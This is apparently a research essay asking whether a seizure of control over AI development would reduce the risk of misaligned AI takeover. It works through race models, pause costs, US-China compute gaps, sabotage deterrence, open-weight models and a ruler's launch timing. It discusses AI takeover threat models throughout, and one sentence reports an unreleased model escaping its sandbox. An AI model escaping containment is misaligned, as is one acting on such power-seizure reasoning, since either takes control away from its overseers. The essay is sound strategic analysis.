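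A controller who took power tomorrow would gain time but might not have the will to use it. If the controller cared little about misalignment, the result could be a very long Plan E. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and they don't cover a world with plenty of time but little concern about misalignment. The case for seizure depends on the risk in that world.

### What a developer can do with a lead

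How much time a leading developer has now depends on its lead time, or how long it could stop before its nearest rival caught up. Carlsmith calls using this time for safety "burning a lead". A developer can also drop out of the race by slowing down and letting others overtake it. It could still publish safety research, but the developers at the front would continue to create the danger.

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap describes how a responsible company might use a lead of 1 to 12 months. It assumes that the company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but would also accept considerable risk to win. It advises them to keep going until their systems can automate AI research, including safety research, and then pause. During the pause, they would spend most of the lead making those systems trustworthy enough to take over managing AI development from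 people. They would leave the rest of the lead for the systems, which would also need time to proceed safely.

The company would pause late because more capable AI gets more safety research done per month and gives researchers stronger systems to study. It might pause earlier if it had an unusually large lead, or if it could not control systems that strong. If foreign rivals advanced mainly by stealing its models and methods, the company would lose little of its lead by slowing down early, since they would slow down with it.

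After handing over to its AI systems, the company would still have competitors. The roadmap describes several ways the company might avoid a disaster anyway. It could find an alignment method cheap enough for everyone and give it away. If safe systems remained expensive to build, it could try to stay ahead of everyone else or persuade governments to restrain them. It could also sabotage its competitors or take over the world. The plan begins with an ordinary commercial lead, and a seizure of control is one of several ways it could end.

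The roadmap calls a misaligned AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome, even with a responsible company in front. That is a reason to want far more than 12 months, but also a reason to distrust the AI systems the company would use to seize power.

### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading company, slowed down by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and says that no incident prompted the delay.

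Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks. Competition therefore limits how often a developer can delay this long without falling behind.

The delay seems to have had very little effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

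Lifland describes a company that delays pretraining "while not stopping R&D". Its researchers can go on designing experiments and improving methods, with help from the AI models they already have. A controller who had defeated every rival would presumably gain about as little from postponing one training run for six weeks, so competition doesn't seem to be the reason the gain is small.

Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

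Limiting the computing power used for research has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress as AI improves AI) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

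These estimates weaken the assumption that eliminating rivals would automatically provide more time. Whoever seized control would have to keep holding back the research while owning all the machines needed to speed it up.

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, also slowed its training in 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training, and that developers might have to pace progress so that society could adapt. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz,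 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails when Anthropic announced its delay.

Competition evidently leaves companies some room to slow down. But OpenAI slowed down after something went wrong, and neither company stopped long enough to show what happens when a lead runs out. Outsiders also had trouble telling how much Anthropic had given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have the same question.

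### What slowing down could cost

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time, even when AI does most of it. If developers move to each new level of capability before they know how to make it safe, he says, they will eventually build something that destroys or disempowers humanity. Anyone who accepts that this could happen but rules out slowing down has, in effect, no plan for those cases. Carlsmith therefore wants governments and companies to build the means of stopping AI development even if they don't yet need to use them.

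Slowing down would also prolong other dangers, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases and lower other risks to civilisation. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this standard. Later years might not, once researchers had made the easier discoveries.

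The calculation depends on both how high the risk is at the start and how fast it falls during the delay. A controller who halted AI for fifty years and learned little about alignment could do more harm by waiting than by proceeding.

A halt is also hard to maintain, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow this progress, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but pauses lasting decades look much harder.

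International restraint might also allow authoritarian countries to catch up. Inspectors may need to know how a new system works to check whether it is safe, and governments would worry about that knowledge reaching their rivals. Restraint could also concentrate power, especially if it put all AI development into one project or relied on one country to police the rest.

Carlsmith is particularly worried about plans to impose restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even by a democratic country or coalition. Seizing control for the sake of safety would deliberately create that dominance. Carlsmith's argument supports buying time, but it supports national regulation more than a seizure, because a regulator can stop a dangerous project without owning any powerful AI.

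### The risk that would remain without a race

Even if all competition ended, developers would still have to solve alignment, and people disagree about how long that would take. Amodei believes developers can make the risk very small if they make the right choices. Lifland and colleagues think making it very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. As Carlsmith describes their view, today's researchers are not intelligent enough to solve the problem, and people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancement to take more than a decade, so on this view even a long pause could end too early.

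More time also helps less if researchers have nothing suitable to study. Some forms of misalignment may appear only in systems strong enough to notice that they are being tested or to plan around their overseers. Researchers can prepare for these on weaker models, but eventually they have to build a stronger one to find out whether their methods work. An unhurried developer can take smaller steps and examine each system for longer, but it still has to build stronger systems unless it gives up on superintelligence. Carlsmith would therefore have developers show that each new level of capability is safe before they move to it, rather than rely on a single long pause.

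The race model can show how this affects the share of risk that comes from racing. In the original model, a team that takes full precautions always succeeds. Suppose instead that alignment is so hard that even the most careful team sometimes fails. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team still chooses a safety level of 0.5, because the change reduces the gains and losses from cutting corners equally. A lone team that gains nothing from speed still takes full precautions.

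| Chance of success with full precautions | Risk with two teams racing | Risk with a lone, fully careful team | Risk due to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

If the best available precautions would nearly always work, racing causes most of the danger, and ending the race would remove most of it. If they would usually fail, the total risk is higher, but less of it comes from racing. So in this example, people who are very pessimistic about alignment have the least to gain from ending the race and changing nothing else, though they are often the most alarmed by it.

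They could reply that the chance of success is not fixed and would rise with time. If ten years of unhurried research raised it from 30% to 90%, the lone team's risk would fall from 70% to 10%. Most of the benefit would then come from what researchers learned in those years, and the case for a seizure would depend on whether the controller paid for that research and acted on its results.

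## Whether a seizure would end the race

A controller can spend years on unhurried research only if nobody else is close behind. That depends on whether the controller has seized one company, one country or the whole world.

### A company, a country or the world

Taking over a leading AI company could be a step towards decisive power, but it would not end the race. If the company's head gained sole command of its systems, and neither the board nor the courts could intervene, competitors at home and abroad would carry on as before, or speed up once they saw what had happened. The government could still arrest the people involved or shut down the data centres, so the new controller might want stronger AI as protection.

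A controller who took over a whole country could close or merge all the AI companies there. Foreign developers would remain, so the effect on the race would depend on the country. In the United States, a seizure would leave China as the main competitor. In China, it would leave the leading companies in place, because they are American. Anywhere else, it would remove hardly any of the competition at the frontier.

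Only control of the world would remove all outside pressure. The controller would have to be able to stop any project, anywhere, that might catch up, for as long as the danger lasted, but would not have to govern every country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches people at most cognitive tasks) might gain such control. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else unless they quickly restrained it. A seizure that began in one country might spread in the same way, but other countries would have some time to react.

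### A single Western project

The closest analysis to one of a national seizure is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if Western countries lawfully merged all their AGI projects into one. The merger would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still race one another. It would reduce competition less if governments could have restrained it through regulation anyway.

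A seizure could either intensify or ease competition with China. The further ahead the US is, the less reason it has to hurry. Pooling all the West's chips should speed up its AI development, and a longer lead would let the project pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is particularly valuable. Development could therefore be faster at first but less rushed at the most dangerous stage.

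But China might respond by speeding up and centralising its own AI development, and could do it better. It might also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project, which might also produce fewer new ideas. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

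A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have the government's best security and fewer systems to protect. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder to steal from it and might start earlier.

Forethought says the merger's net effect on racing between the US and China is unclear. Its tentative best guess is that racing would intensify and that the merger would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson worry more about the concentration of power, and put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks misalignment is more dangerous might be more willing to accept the merger, but would still need a reason to expect it to reduce racing.

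A country can speed up its AI development and still have its lead shrink. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose China is eight months behind and the merger makes American AI development 25% faster. If China's pace doesn't change, then after a year the US has made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace and China has made 12, so the gap has grown to 11 months. If China also speeds up by 25%, the gap is still eight months' worth of progress at the old pace, but China can now cover it in 6.4 months. Both countries then have more dangerous AI than they would have had without the merger, and the US has less time to stop before China catches up.

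An illegal seizure could provoke the same reactions and leave fewer ways to calm them. Hadshar and Davidson write that a well-designed project could limit its own powers, let many companies adapt and sell its models, and show outsiders what its systems can do. They doubt that such checks would hold once the project became very powerful, but a lawful project would at least start with courts and a legislature that could try to enforce them. A controller who had just broken the country's laws could make the same promises, but foreign governments would have little reason to believe them. Some researchers would probably refuse to work for the new regime, and those who left could take what they knew to a rival. The controller's one clear advantage would be the freedom to stop AI development without asking voters or shareholders.

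### How far behind China is

Forethought accepts that a single project might reduce racing if China lacked the computing power to respond. Evidence from late 2026 gives this possibility some support.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. It estimated that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*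 projects that the Chinese site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

Comparing single sites can mislead, since a country might spread its chips over many. But of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed in depth, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Broader measures also favour the US. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the US has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

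Smuggling would not soon close the gap in production. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, even if it smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia, but Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

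Yet Wang puts the American lead in AI models at only six to nine months. The large US advantage in chips has not so far produced a longer one. A controller in Washington who stopped work completely could expect Chinese developers to catch up in less than a year, unless they also slowed down.

Computing power may matter more once AI does nearly all the research, because a country with seven times as many chips could run many more AI researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a country with fully automated AI research might expand it so fast that it reached superintelligence and left its rivals far behind, even if they had started only months behind. Such a lead would help a controller escape competition, but the prospect of it would also give China a strong reason to act early.

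### How other states might respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Each side holds back because it expects the other to disable its project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

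A seizure meant to keep AI under control would look to other states much like a bid for total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and that pursuing total dominance through it could count as an act of war. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. Even if whoever seized control only wanted to make AI safe, they could not easily prove it to these countries.

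Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a dilemma for any country that tries to build superintelligence first. If its rivals can spy on the project, they may keep up with it; even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. If they cannot, they may attack before the project succeeds, because afterwards they would be at the winner's mercy. A country could avoid a serious risk of war only if at least one of these conditions held:

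- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean for them.
- It can hide how close it is.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

If someone overthrew a government to control AI, rivals would almost certainly understand the stakes. Secrecy would also be difficult, because foreign intelligence services can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The remaining possibility is that rivals are confident of winning, which requires the kind of close race that the seizure was supposed to end.

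Fear of domination could also lead a rival to accept a large risk of losing control of AI. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the US. The US considers being dominated as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would build superintelligence. After a seizure in Washington, the Chinese government could reason the same way, and might put its chance of being dominated well above 20%.

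Critics doubt that rivals would respond so forcefully. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a rival might never decide that the moment to act had arrived, because progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. An attack on American data centres could also bring nuclear retaliation, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies on states being able to see one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

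These doubts apply less to a sudden seizure than to ordinary AI development. A coup is public, so foreign governments could see that someone had taken power with AI without having to judge the abilities of an unreleased model. It would be less obvious if a leader removed the checks on their own power one by one.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, developers could restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and attacks on hardware would probably miss much of it. Its author describes tabletop exercises in which the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game, in which the countries that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Such games show what the players find plausible, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do.

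Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Protecting a project from attack would take money and time away from research, and they think a state that expected a strong response would not try for dominance. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to interfere.

Protecting AI projects better against hacking and other sabotage could increase the danger. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the projects became very resistant to such attacks, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A controller whose power depended on AI would have strong reason to protect it that well.

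A more fundamental reply is that superintelligence might not give anyone the power to dominate a nuclear state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack, but whoever seized control would also be unable to force China to stop building AI, so the race could continue. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

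They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a seizure in the US could push China into a race it has not fully joined.

The threat of sabotage also affects the baseline, which is the risk of losing control of AI if nobody seizes power. If the threat restrained everyone, it would lower that risk, and a seizure would have to bring it lower still to be an improvement. Someone who seized control of only one country would still have competitors if the threat restrained nobody.

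### Growing from one country to the world

A controller might hope to outgrow the other countries without fighting them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what would happen if economic growth kept accelerating after AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and that one country starts at twice the size of another. If the larger economy grows by 20% in the first year and the smaller by 10%, then after three years the larger one is about 2.8 times the size of the smaller. The gap keeps widening, and on this argument the leader eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output.

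*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* treats one objection as fairly convincing, that countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology. A commenter replies that leaks would stop once AI did all the research, because no humans would have the important knowledge and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. A country whose government had just fallen to an AI-assisted coup could not count on other countries to hold back from either response.

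This route also conflicts with the purpose of the seizure. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up or intervene. Improvement that fast would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. A controller who needed to outgrow the rest of the world before feeling safe would have to postpone that work until the most dangerous period was over.

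### Published models and know-how

A controller who could stop every other government would still have to deal with AI that is already public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and closing the company that made it does not delete the copies people already have.

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

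Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months in computer security, where a controller would have particular reason to fear other people's AI. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, so a controller who took these over could start with a longer lead over the public than any of these figures.

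If every frontier company closed tomorrow, people around the world would still have AI about as good as the best products of a few months ago. They could modify it and use it to help develop better models. Training a much stronger model would be harder, because it takes large data centres, and a controller with worldwide reach could find and close most of those. The race would slow, perhaps a great deal, but it could start again wherever enforcement was weak.

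The knowledge of how to build advanced AI would also survive, because thousands of researchers have it and have published much of it. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that sabotaging individual projects would not stop the improvements in algorithms and hardware that drive some of the progress in AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre after an attack, and that developers may learn to spread training over many sites or move it underground.

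Taking away most of the world's chips would therefore work only for a time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, in about two and a half years a data centre the size of Horinger could do what Colossus 2 can do now. Even if the controller slowed this progress by suppressing research, the amount of computing power it could safely leave in private hands would keep shrinking.

So the controller would have to keep enforcing the ban and tighten it over time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* suggests basing the limits on advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than a new model's abilities. At first, inspectors might need to watch only a few factories and the largest data centres. After enough progress in algorithms, they would have to watch ordinary data centres too.

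None of these methods depends on a seizure. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide, which would help a treaty's inspectors as much as a dictator's. Governments can also restrict new open-weight models by law. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Neither a ban nor a controller's decree would recall the models people already have.

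Enforcement would have to continue after the controller died or was overthrown, unless someone had solved alignment by then. If a ruler held back AI for ten years but fell from power before alignment was solved, the old weights and the knowledge of how to improve on them would still exist. The ruler's successors or rivals abroad could resume development, using any better chips and algorithms developed in the meantime.

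## Whether a controller without rivals would slow down

A controller that could keep every other AI project shut down for as long as the danger lasts would have no competitor forcing it to hurry, but nobody could make it wait.

### Why a secure ruler might wait

A ruler who controlled the world would already have wealth, protection and AI systems able to do most human work. Building superintelligence would add to these if it obeyed, but the ruler would lose them all if it took over. If the ruler's present position is worth 90% of what obedient superintelligence would offer, building it at a takeover risk above 10% is worse than never building it. Waiting a year for a safer version means going without only the remaining 10% for that year.

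With no rival to fear, even a selfish ruler therefore has good reason to be careful, like the lone team in the race model.

A ruler might even wait too long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this with a swimmer who means to go in but always finds the water too cold. Each time a launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefit is still to come, so the people in charge postpone again. Delay could also continue indefinitely if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about it when a single actor controls the timing. For someone who cares only about keeping control of AI, endless delay would be a good outcome, provided the ban stayed in force after the ruler's death.

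### A ruler with 20 years to live

This patience depends on having plenty of time. Rulers grow old, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing.

In his paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they live, leaving out future generations. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If superintelligence succeeded, people would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, someone with 40 years left would expect to live longer by launching it as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

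There is usually a third choice, which is to wait while safety research lowers the risk. But people go on dying in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

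If the risk is already below this level, the best choice is to launch at once.

For a ruler who can expect to live another 20 years, *m*₀ is 1/20, or 0.05, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, *k* is about 0.105. The ruler launches at a risk of 0.0493 / 0.155, or about 32%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 4.3 years to fall that far.

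At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 3 percentage points. But the ruler has a 5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that has a 68% chance of success. This lowers the ruler's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 3 points too, so the ruler gains nothing more by waiting.

The table compares this ruler with an average person, who has 40 years left. The average person's waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

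| Yearly reduction in risk | Highest risk the ruler accepts | Ruler's wait if the risk starts at 50% | Highest risk an average person accepts | Average person's wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | None | 69% | None |
| 10% | 32% | 4.3 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7% | 2.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |

When research progresses slowly, the ruler gains little by waiting and launches despite an enormous risk. Fast progress makes even an elderly ruler fairly careful, because a short wait lowers the risk so much.

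In the earlier comparison between a seizure and continued competition, the race carried a risk of 30%. If this ruler faced the same risk on taking power, and research reduced it by a tenth each year, they would launch immediately. The seizure would then have added its own danger without gaining any time.

How long the ruler would wait depends on their age and how long they expect superintelligence to let them live. With 60 years left instead of 20, the ruler would wait nearly 13 years, until the risk had fallen to 13%. A ruler with 20 years left who expected superintelligence to extend that to only 40 would wait almost 11 years, until the risk had fallen to 16%. The ruler would also wait longer if they cared less about the distant future. One who valued each year of life 3% less than the year before would wait six years, until the risk had fallen to 27%.

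Bostrom also finds that people who are poor, ill or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable. An ageing dictator is comfortable and so has reason to wait, but may hurry because he has little time left. Bostrom's model includes only the risk that AI kills everyone. A ruler could also lose power to an AI that left people alive, which is a further reason for caution.

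A controller could reduce the pressure by working on ageing first. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. For them, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten does today. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. A controller who wanted treatment only for themselves and was willing to skip the trials might get it sooner.

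Even a patient controller might at first develop AI faster than the race would have, and slow down only after reaching AGI. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to stay fast for about a year before slowing. In many of the paper's cases, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before launching it fully, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one example, where AGI would normally be five years away, the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

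Readers of the paper objected that people also care about their children and about humanity's future. Bostrom agreed and said the paper examines one part of ethics in isolation and does not endorse it as a complete view. Caring about others is not always a reason to delay, since a young person might want an early launch for the sake of an ailing parent. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and likened the paper's stance to that of someone who would kill any number of people to go on living.

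These are strong objections to letting the model guide a whole society, but weaker ones to using it to predict what a usurper would do, because someone who has overthrown a government may well put their own survival first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A selfish person counts only their own life, not the future generations that humanity would lose in a disaster.

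Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to raise the total risk to humanity when these dangers are large compared with the risk from AI. But they give a world ruler less reason to hurry than they give anyone else, because a ruler with worldwide surveillance could suppress some of them without superintelligence.

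### When staying in power takes stronger AI

The argument so far has assumed that only illness and old age threaten the ruler. But someone who has just seized power has shown everyone else that it is possible. Officials may plot, soldiers may hesitate to follow orders, and engineers may tamper with the AI systems that keep the ruler in place. The ban on other projects also becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Stronger AI could help the ruler detect conspiracies, search for hidden data centres and replace people the ruler does not trust.

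The formula for the ageing ruler gives a rough estimate of the effect of insecurity. Suppose opponents also have about a 10% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler, who considers losing power as bad as dying and expects superintelligence to remove both dangers. The highest risk the ruler would accept then rises from 32% to 58%.

Research on nuclear weapons provides some evidence that insecure rulers think this way. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that leaders of personalist dictatorships, where power is concentrated in one person, are especially likely to see nuclear weapons as a solution to their worries about staying in power. These leaders also face fewer constraints. Weeks explains in *On Wisconsin*, a university alumni magazine, that seeking the bomb often does serious harm to a country's relations with other states, but that an unconstrained leader does not feel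 that harm in the same way.

Nuclear weapons appeal to rulers partly because they deter foreign invasion. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies to deter, though a ruler of one country still would. Advanced AI could also be far more useful than a nuclear weapon against threats at home.

However, an insecure ruler might also fear the AI. Many dictators have kept their armies divided because a strong army can carry out a coup, and superintelligence would be much stronger than any army. Whether insecurity leads to haste therefore depends on whether the ruler trusts the AI more than the people around them. Someone who has just won power against human opposition, with the help of apparently loyal AI systems, would probably trust the AI more.

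### Haste inside the ruling group

Rulers seldom govern alone, and the people who share power may hurry because of one another. This internal time pressure can exist even if nobody outside the group poses a threat.

In one thought experiment about alignment, a group of people has no outside reason to hurry, yet the scenario still ends in an early launch. The people have made themselves more intelligent with a method they keep improving, and they try each new version on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They then build a limited AI that copies them into computers, where they can work for as long as they like without fear of a competing project.

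The limited AI keeps the group calm and sane. It also guarantees that the next AI they build will pursue exactly the goals they give it. A majority can vote to launch this more powerful AI, which would then act on its own authority. A majority can also vote to exclude members from that decision. One proposal for the new AI's goals is popular, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. The group plans to spend a long time checking it.

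Then the members with the newest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. The others could discover this at any time and take away their votes. If the enhancements continue, the next generation's values may be different again. The newest members can protect what they now care about only by launching the AI soon. As the most intelligent people in the group, they are probably also the most persuasive. They can give honest reasons to hurry, such as the danger that a later generation will hide a change in its values. The group launches the AI before anyone has finished checking its goals.

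Researchers can overlook a serious flaw in such goals for years. One proposal was for an AI to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and to settle their disagreements through a kind of parliament. This turned out to give extra influence to anyone who wanted to hurt other people. An AI that faithfully pursued those goals could do terrible harm, and people might have no way to correct it.

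More ordinary politics could have the same effect. Suppose a country needs a two-thirds vote to launch superintelligence, and the side with the votes is slowly shrinking. That side might launch early rather than let its opponents block the launch or choose different goals. After a seizure, the factions might be a ruler's generals and ministers, or two possible heirs to a dying ruler.

It doesn't take much hostility to make this worthwhile. Suppose a faction thinks that launching now carries a 20% chance of disaster, and that waiting ten years would lower this to 5%. It also expects a 50% chance of losing power to the other faction in that time. It values a successful launch under its own control at 1, and one under the other faction's control at *v*. Launching now is worth 0.8, and waiting is worth

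0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × *v*).

A faction does better by launching now than by waiting if *v* is below about 0.68, so it would launch early even if it considered the other side's success two-thirds as good as its own. In the race model's terms, an enmity of about a third is enough to recreate a race inside a government that has no competitors.

The thought experiment illustrates a possibility but doesn't show how likely it is. It also makes the unusually generous assumption that the AI is certain to pursue the goals it is given, whereas real factions would be gambling on alignment as well. If they guaranteed each other a share in the final decision, they could reduce the pressure to launch early for fear of being excluded. But having broken a country's constitution, they might find it hard to trust such guarantees.

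### Who would end up in charge

The calculations above take the controller's attitude to risk as given, but only someone willing to risk a seizure would become the controller. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance of success. Anyone who attempts it has accepted a 40% chance of prison or death, and may not slow down to avoid a 10% chance of an AI takeover.

The warning that AI may not stay obedient mostly deters people who already worry about that, so whoever seizes control is likely to be more confident than average that the AI is safe, and to see less need to slow down.

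A usurper who seized power out of fear that the race would kill everyone might be an exception. That person may have accepted the danger of a coup only because doing nothing seemed worse, and would have a strong reason to stop once the race was over. Gaining power can also make a risk-taker more cautious, since a ruler has more to lose than a plotter. People who argue for seizure hope that the controller would be this kind of person and would stay that way.

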